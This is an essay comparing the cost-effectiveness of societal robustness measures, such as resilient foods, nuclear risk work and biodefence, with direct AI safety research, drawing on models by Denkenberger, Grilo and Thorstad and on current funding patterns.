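A reader commenting on Cappelen and colleagues' paper objected that people like Yudkowsky mainly propose pausing or halting AI, which is nothing like giving the climber chalk. A halt would keep her close to the ground. Someone who accepts all four premises could still support conditions that make a halt easier, such as trust between governments.

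### Spreading knowledge and strong AI

Some defensive work produces knowledge that attackers can use. Scientists studying how to stop a virus may make a more infectious version of it, and a software patch can show hackers which flaw to exploit. Defenders can reduce the danger by repairing a flaw before describing it and by limiting access to the most dangerous biological data. Whether such work helps on balance depends on how much it improves defences and how quickly people install them. Other defences, such as clean air, food reserves and offline backups, require hardly any dangerous knowledge.

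The trade-off is largest for AI itself. Vitalik Buterin warns against an "open source bad" mentality because he wants AI spread widely enough that no single actor gets far ahead. He would rather help potential victims defend themselves ("armor the sheep") than rely on a dominant power to hunt down every attacker. But he does not think openness justifies speeding up frontier AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

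Buterin has doubts about whether a balance would last. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that exponential growth preserves the ratio between rivals, but faster-than-exponential growth widens it. Suppose one AI starts out twice as capable as another, and each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. By the time the leader's capability has grown fivefold, its rival's has grown by only two-thirds, and the ratio has risen from 2 to 6. In that case, sharing AI once would not maintain a balance, and people would have to keep sharing each advance.

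Wide access also gives more people the chance to misuse AI. Suppose each group with unrestricted access to a powerful model has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it. These takeover risks are also invented, on the assumption that the first few rivals contribute most to a balance of power.

| Groups with access | Risk of takeover | Risk of misuse | Approximate total |
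| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 20 | 7% | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 9.5% | 16% |

On these numbers, sharing the model with a few independent groups is best. The ideal number of groups would be higher if misuse were less likely, or if defence needed strong AI in every town. The form of access also matters. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can offer it to many users while refusing dangerous requests and cutting off anyone who misuses it. Once people can download the model, the developer loses those controls, but it also cannot stop its rivals from using the model to defend themselves. Buterin has a strong reason to value that independence, because he fears an inescapable world government as well as rogue AI.

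### Which measures are likely to help

Clean indoor air, respirators, food reserves and offline backups fairly clearly reduce the risk on balance. They reveal little that attackers can use, do not make AI more capable, and would probably affect when advanced AI arrives only by preventing large disasters. Securing model weights and keeping humans in control of nuclear launches also look beneficial, because any false confidence they created would have to be large to outweigh the protection.

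Peace between great powers probably lowers the risk too, because it reduces the pressure to race and makes agreements easier, although it could also bring AI sooner. It is less clear that faster economic growth lowers the risk, because its effect depends on whether safety research keeps up. A well-publicised shutdown system could lower the risk, or raise it if companies used the system to justify riskier launches. Stronger governments could also lower or raise it, since they might either restrain AI or race to build it. The effect is least clear for releasing the strongest models for anyone to download. That could prevent one actor from dominating everyone else, but nobody can take the models back if misuse turns out to be the greater danger.

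## Robustness or direct AI safety work

A peace treaty, a stockpile of respirators and a team studying deception in AI models might all lower the risk from AI. A funder choosing how to spend $100 million needs to compare how much each would help. Direct AI safety work is research and testing on the AI systems themselves, such as alignment research or tests for dangerous abilities.

### What the next $100 million buys

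For a funder who wants to prevent existential catastrophes, the useful comparison is:

value per dollar = (cut in risk from the project's own hazard + cut in AI risk) / cost

The second term is how sensitive AI risk is to the condition, multiplied by how much the project changes that condition. This term can be negative. A danger that falls under both terms, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, should count only once. The figures in this table are invented.

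| Next $100 million spent on | Cut in own hazard | Cut in AI risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food production without sunlight | 0.010 points | 0.001 points | 0.011 points |
| Relations between nuclear powers | 0.002 points | 0.006 points | 0.008 points |
| AI safety research | none | 0.009 points | 0.009 points |

All three projects lower AI risk. The food project lowers it least but is the best use of money overall, because it helps so much with famine. A funder who cared only about AI risk would choose the research.

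The ranking also depends on how much has already been spent. If the first $100 million for food pays for the cheapest and most useful preparations, the second $100 million will achieve less, and AI safety research may then be a better use of the money.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

*Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) makes this kind of comparison for foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year's food.

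They built two versions of their model. One takes several inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses Sandberg's own judgements. Both versions draw each input at random from a range, thousands of times, to show how uncertain the answer is. These are the average inputs for nuclear war:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual chance of a full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
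| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |

Multiplying the first four rows gives a gain of about 1.5 percentage points of humanity's potential in the survey version and 0.5 points in Sandberg's. The survey version also includes a gain of about the same size for smaller shocks that cut world harvests by a tenth.

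On the AI side, the average inputs imply a risk of about 5% over the next century. They also assume that 500 safety researchers will be at work by the time dangerous AI arrives, at $6 million each over a career, or $3 billion in all. Doubling that effort would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. The next researcher is worth 1.4 times the average of the extra 500, because returns diminish, and each recruit eventually brings the field 2.3 researchers, counting the recruit. So:

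risk removed by one recruit = 5% × (3% / 500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.001 percentage points

The results show how many times more cost-effective resilient foods are than AI safety work beyond the $3 billion, and the estimated probability, under each version, that resilient foods are more cost-effective.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
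| Average over about $100 million | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

Using only the average inputs would give food an even larger advantage. The full model's results are probably more favorable to AI safety because some of its random draws have very few safety researchers, which makes an additional one very valuable. For this reason, Denkenberger and colleagues trust the confidence figures more than the ratios.

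Even those figures cover only uncertainty about the inputs. Denkenberger and colleagues say that uncertainty about the model itself, and about predicting the far future at all, is larger and should lower confidence considerably. Only eight of the 32 researchers they approached answered the survey, and four of them had links to ALLFED, the resilient-foods nonprofit that ran it.

In an evaluation for The Unjournal, one reviewer pointed out that a mediocre case for food would look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety, and that the paper never compares either with doing nothing. The reviewer called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove about 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. The reviewer also doubted the 400-fold figure, because the first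 dollar buys nothing if a food is useless until it is fully developed. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that early research and planning are cheap and improve the odds by themselves.

*Speedrun*, a quick assessment of pilot projects for resilient foods, gives a separate and very rough estimate that is far less favourable. It puts the cost of cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points at about $260 million, with a range from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Even the pessimistic end of the survey version implies only about $50 million. The middle of Denkenberger and colleagues' range for AI safety is roughly $220 million, so on *Speedrun*'s central figure resilient foods and AI safety would be about equally cost-effective.

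The model provides little evidence on whether resilient foods lower AI risk, because it treats nuclear war and AI as independent. The one exception is that survey respondents were asked to count worse values being built into advanced AI among the effects of a nuclear war. In their reply to the reviewers, Denkenberger and colleagues list other connections, such as the destruction of chip factories and pressure to use autonomous systems after a war. If resilient foods really are 20 times better, that is mainly because of their effect on famine.

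### How the assumptions about AI have aged

In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year and considered $3 billion a cautious assumption for total spending. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, estimates that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. Under the model's assumptions, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, so a total of $9 billion instead of $3 billion would cut that value to a third and shift the comparison towards spending on food.

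Shorter timelines favour AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that advanced AI would make resilient foods useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If that happened five years after the money was spent, their benefit would fall to a quarter in the survey version and a fifteenth in Sandberg's. Doubling the AI risk to Ord's 10% would also double the value of safety work.

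With all three changes, food research's average advantage falls from 20 times to 7.5 times in the survey version, and from 10 times to none in Sandberg's. This rough adjustment leaves out the higher cost of the food research and any change in how useful a safety researcher is, but it shows that the 2022 confidence figures can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues thought AI safety was more important than preparing for the loss of industry and should receive more money overall. But they concluded that the next dollar would be better spent on those preparations, and favoured spending some money on them straight away.

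### Grilo's case for putting AI first

Vasco Grilo, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, reaches a very different view, although he works as a contractor for ALLFED. He puts the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. He starts by multiplying three probabilities:

- a 1.31% annual chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22% chance that the world then cannot produce enough food
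- a one in a million chance that the shortage kills everyone

The product is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. He then takes the geometric mean of this and a much lower estimate, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, from the history of deaths in war.

The one-in-a-million figure is the weakest step. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so it describes the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, not in a year of global famine. Grilo cites a guess of 0.001% to 0.01% by Luke Oman, who has co-written research on nuclear winter. That is 10 to 100 times higher, though Oman was considering a war that produced more smoke.

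Grilo guesses that the annual extinction risk from AI is 0.001%, about 1.7 million times his nuclear figure. He also estimates that the world spends about $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk but spent only $114 million on AI safety research in 2023. He therefore advises donors who want to prevent extinction to focus on AI.

He accepts that preventing nuclear war has indirect benefits, including better relations between the United States and China, which could lower AI risk. But he thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best projects for preventing nuclear war were also the best for improving cooperation on AI. A donor who wants that cooperation should probably fund it directly.

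By his numbers, a project that cut AI risk by one part in 1.7 million would prevent as much extinction risk as abolishing nuclear war. If he is right, nuclear work reduces extinction risk almost entirely through its effects on other risks, and the most important number in the comparison is how much AI risk depends on peace.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Grilo's nuclear estimate and the survey version of the food model differ by a factor of about 400 million, mostly because of one step.

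| Step | Survey version | Grilo | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual chance of the disaster | 0.6% | 0.055% | 11 |
| Long-term loss if it happens | 42% | 0.0001% | 420,000 |
| Adjustment for the history of war | none | divides by 93 | 93 |

The middle row compares two different losses. Grilo counts only extinction. The survey also included a collapse without recovery, and damage to people's values that makes later catastrophes more likely. Someone could believe that a nuclear war would almost certainly leave survivors but would still ruin much of humanity's future. Grilo thinks a full recovery would be extremely likely, but no historical case is similar enough to settle the question.

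Differing definitions cannot explain all of the disagreement between estimates. Grilo compares his figure with a forecast from a tournament in which the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2050 at 0.01%. Spread over 2023 to 2050, that is about 0.00036% a year, roughly 600,000 times Grilo's annual figure. The median specialist in nuclear war put the risk by 2050 at 0.12%.

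Grilo suspects that people tend to choose probabilities between 1% and 99% for each step they do not understand, which makes the product of those probabilities far too high. Trusting a detailed model too much can instead make the estimate far too low. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that Grilo's model is badly wrong and that Ord's figure of roughly 0.001% a year is right, the risk is at least one in a billion a year. That is about 170 times Grilo's estimate, though still 10,000 times lower than Ord's. Grilo agrees that very low estimates deserve suspicion, but thinks the history of war justifies one here.

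Averaging published figures would not solve the problem. Aird (2020) lists nuclear risk estimates from 0.005% to about 6% over roughly a century in a database, and warns that the estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Many of the people who made them had also seen one another's numbers, so agreement between the estimates is weak evidence.

### What high AI risk does to other causes

If people prevent a nuclear winter in 2030 and AI ends civilization in 2040, they have gained ten years, not the long-term future. When AI poses a single danger that comes after the others:

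chance of reaching the long-term future = (1 − other risks) × (1 − AI risk)

If other risks are 2% and AI risk is 10%, cutting the other risks by 0.1 percentage points raises the chance of reaching the long-term future by 0.09 points. If AI risk is 90%, the same cut raises it by only 0.01 points. Cutting AI risk by 0.1 points raises it by 0.098 points in both cases. At 90% AI risk, preventing other disasters is therefore about a tenth as valuable for the long term as an equal cut in AI risk.

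The philosopher David Thorstad has studied what happens when the danger returns every century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows that if the total risk per century is always *r*, then:

value of cutting this century's risk = (cut / *r*) × value of one century

The value is low when *r* is high because humanity would probably not survive many more centuries anyway. It can expect about four more centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and about 99 if it is 1%. Thorstad applies this to an earlier study of a $250 billion programme that would cut biological risk by 1%. Under one of the study's risk estimates, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If it reduces only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $1,800 and $5,000 when total risk is 1% per century, and to between $35,000 and $100,000 when it is 20%. Thorstad's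 benchmark for good global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

Thorstad argues that "existential risk pessimism", the belief that existential risk is very high, weakens the case for reducing that risk, though people often assume it strengthens it. According to an EA Forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he concludes that the case is strongest when risk is low. The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. For example, a well-aligned superintelligence might remove most other dangers for good. Thorstad thinks such a permanent fall in risk is unlikely.

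His argument does not by itself favour AI safety over robustness, because in his formula a high *r* reduces the value of every cut in risk by the same proportion, including a cut in this century's AI risk. The belief that AI is a one-time risk with a fairly safe future after it does favour AI safety.

### Lives saved in the present

Someone who survives an epidemic in 2027 gains at least the years before any AI catastrophe. Suppose they would normally live another 50 years, but there is a 90% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years. They can still expect to live 14 more years on average, or 28% of the normal benefit, while humanity's chance of reaching the long-term future has fallen to 10%. If the AI risk is 10%, they can expect 46 years. As AI risk rises, this present benefit shrinks more slowly than the chance of reaching the long-term future, and it does not depend on any claim about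 the distant future.

That benefit may be large enough to justify a project even if it has no effect on AI. Denkenberger and colleagues report that preparing for a 10% fall in harvests could save a life for $0.20 to $400. They give a range of $16 to $12,000 for AI safety, counting only people alive when the catastrophe happens, and $900 to $7,000 for leading global health charities. The food figures come from an earlier study that Denkenberger co-wrote, and the doubts about the cost of the research also apply to these figures.

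Grilo thinks nuclear war has almost no chance of causing extinction, but he still regards work against nuclear war as potentially good value. One charity evaluator estimated that lobbying for smaller nuclear arsenals is about 5,000 times as cost-effective as top global health charities. Grilo cuts that estimate by 99%, to about 50 times. He wants donors to judge nuclear work by this kind of ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

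Present lives also matter more if the future population is small. Thorstad discusses projections in which birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The roughly eight billion people alive now would then be a substantial share of the people extinction could affect.

### Defences that arrive too late

As with slow institutional reforms, a defence does nothing about risks that have passed before it is ready:

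cut in AI risk = total AI risk × share still ahead × proportion that the defence removes

If total AI risk is 10%, with 60% of that risk coming before a defence is in place, and the defence cuts the rest by a quarter, then the defence reduces total risk by 10% × 40% × 25%, or one percentage point. Applying the quarter to the full 10% would wrongly give a reduction of 2.5 points.

Faster AI progress can make this much worse. METR found one such speedup at Anthropic, where work on well-specified tasks became roughly twice as fast. The table assumes a total AI risk of 10%, spread evenly over either five or ten years.

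| Defence | Risk spread over ten years | Risk spread over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready in six years, removes a quarter | 1 point | 0 |
| Ready in two years, removes a quarter | 2 points | 1.5 points |
| Ready in two years, removes a tenth | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

The strong but slow defence is better than the weak but fast one over ten years. Over five years, the slow defence is worthless against AI, though it might still save lives in an ordinary disaster. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would be a good reason to prefer stored respirators to rebuilding the ventilation in every school, although it would not necessarily halve the period in which the danger occurs. AI will also speed up some defences, because it can help write software patches and design vaccines, but builders will still have to install pipes and fans.

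Direct AI safety work can also arrive too late. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate the cost of a researcher's whole career, but someone who begins a doctorate in 2026 may contribute little before the most dangerous systems exist. Testing a model that a company is about to release helps sooner. A fair comparison must therefore estimate when each robustness or safety project would start to help.

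### Who pays for resilience

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the clearest example of a funder treating resilience as a response to AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads this work, describes the programme in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and work on AI's effects on young people. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports a broader commitment of at least $1 billion over a year, which also covers medical research, jobs and other programmes.

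Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that OpenAI's foundation now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". He compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safer as societies added fire brigades, building codes and circuit breakers. Those defences took millennia for fire and decades for electricity, and he thinks the ones for AI have to be ready within years. The foundation favours biological defences that work against any pathogen, and it plans to help important organisations that cannot afford their own cyber defence. The foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's success, so it has a financial reason to prefer defences to limits on AI development, although the defences may be just as useful.

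Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI safety funder bulletin* calculated its $400 million figure for 2025 by adding up public grants from two funds, one for the transition to advanced AI and one for global catastrophic risks. The $1 billion figure for 2026 is a forecast. Neither figure shows how much is for societal defences.

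Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, reports directing over $50 million in 2025 to more than 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risks, including talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Longview also helped start a $10 million nuclear consortium to revive philanthropy in that field. Smaller sums come from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, whose projects range from monitors for scheming AI agents to a system for detecting disguised biological threats.

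Funders' labels make it hard to compare spending on robustness with spending on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" includes alignment research, while the Frontier Model Forum's "AI Safety Fund" pays for biological defence. A donor looking for neglected work has to check individual projects. For example, food is not among the foundation's first four areas, so someone else would probably have to provide the roughly $100 million that Denkenberger and colleagues wanted for resilient foods.
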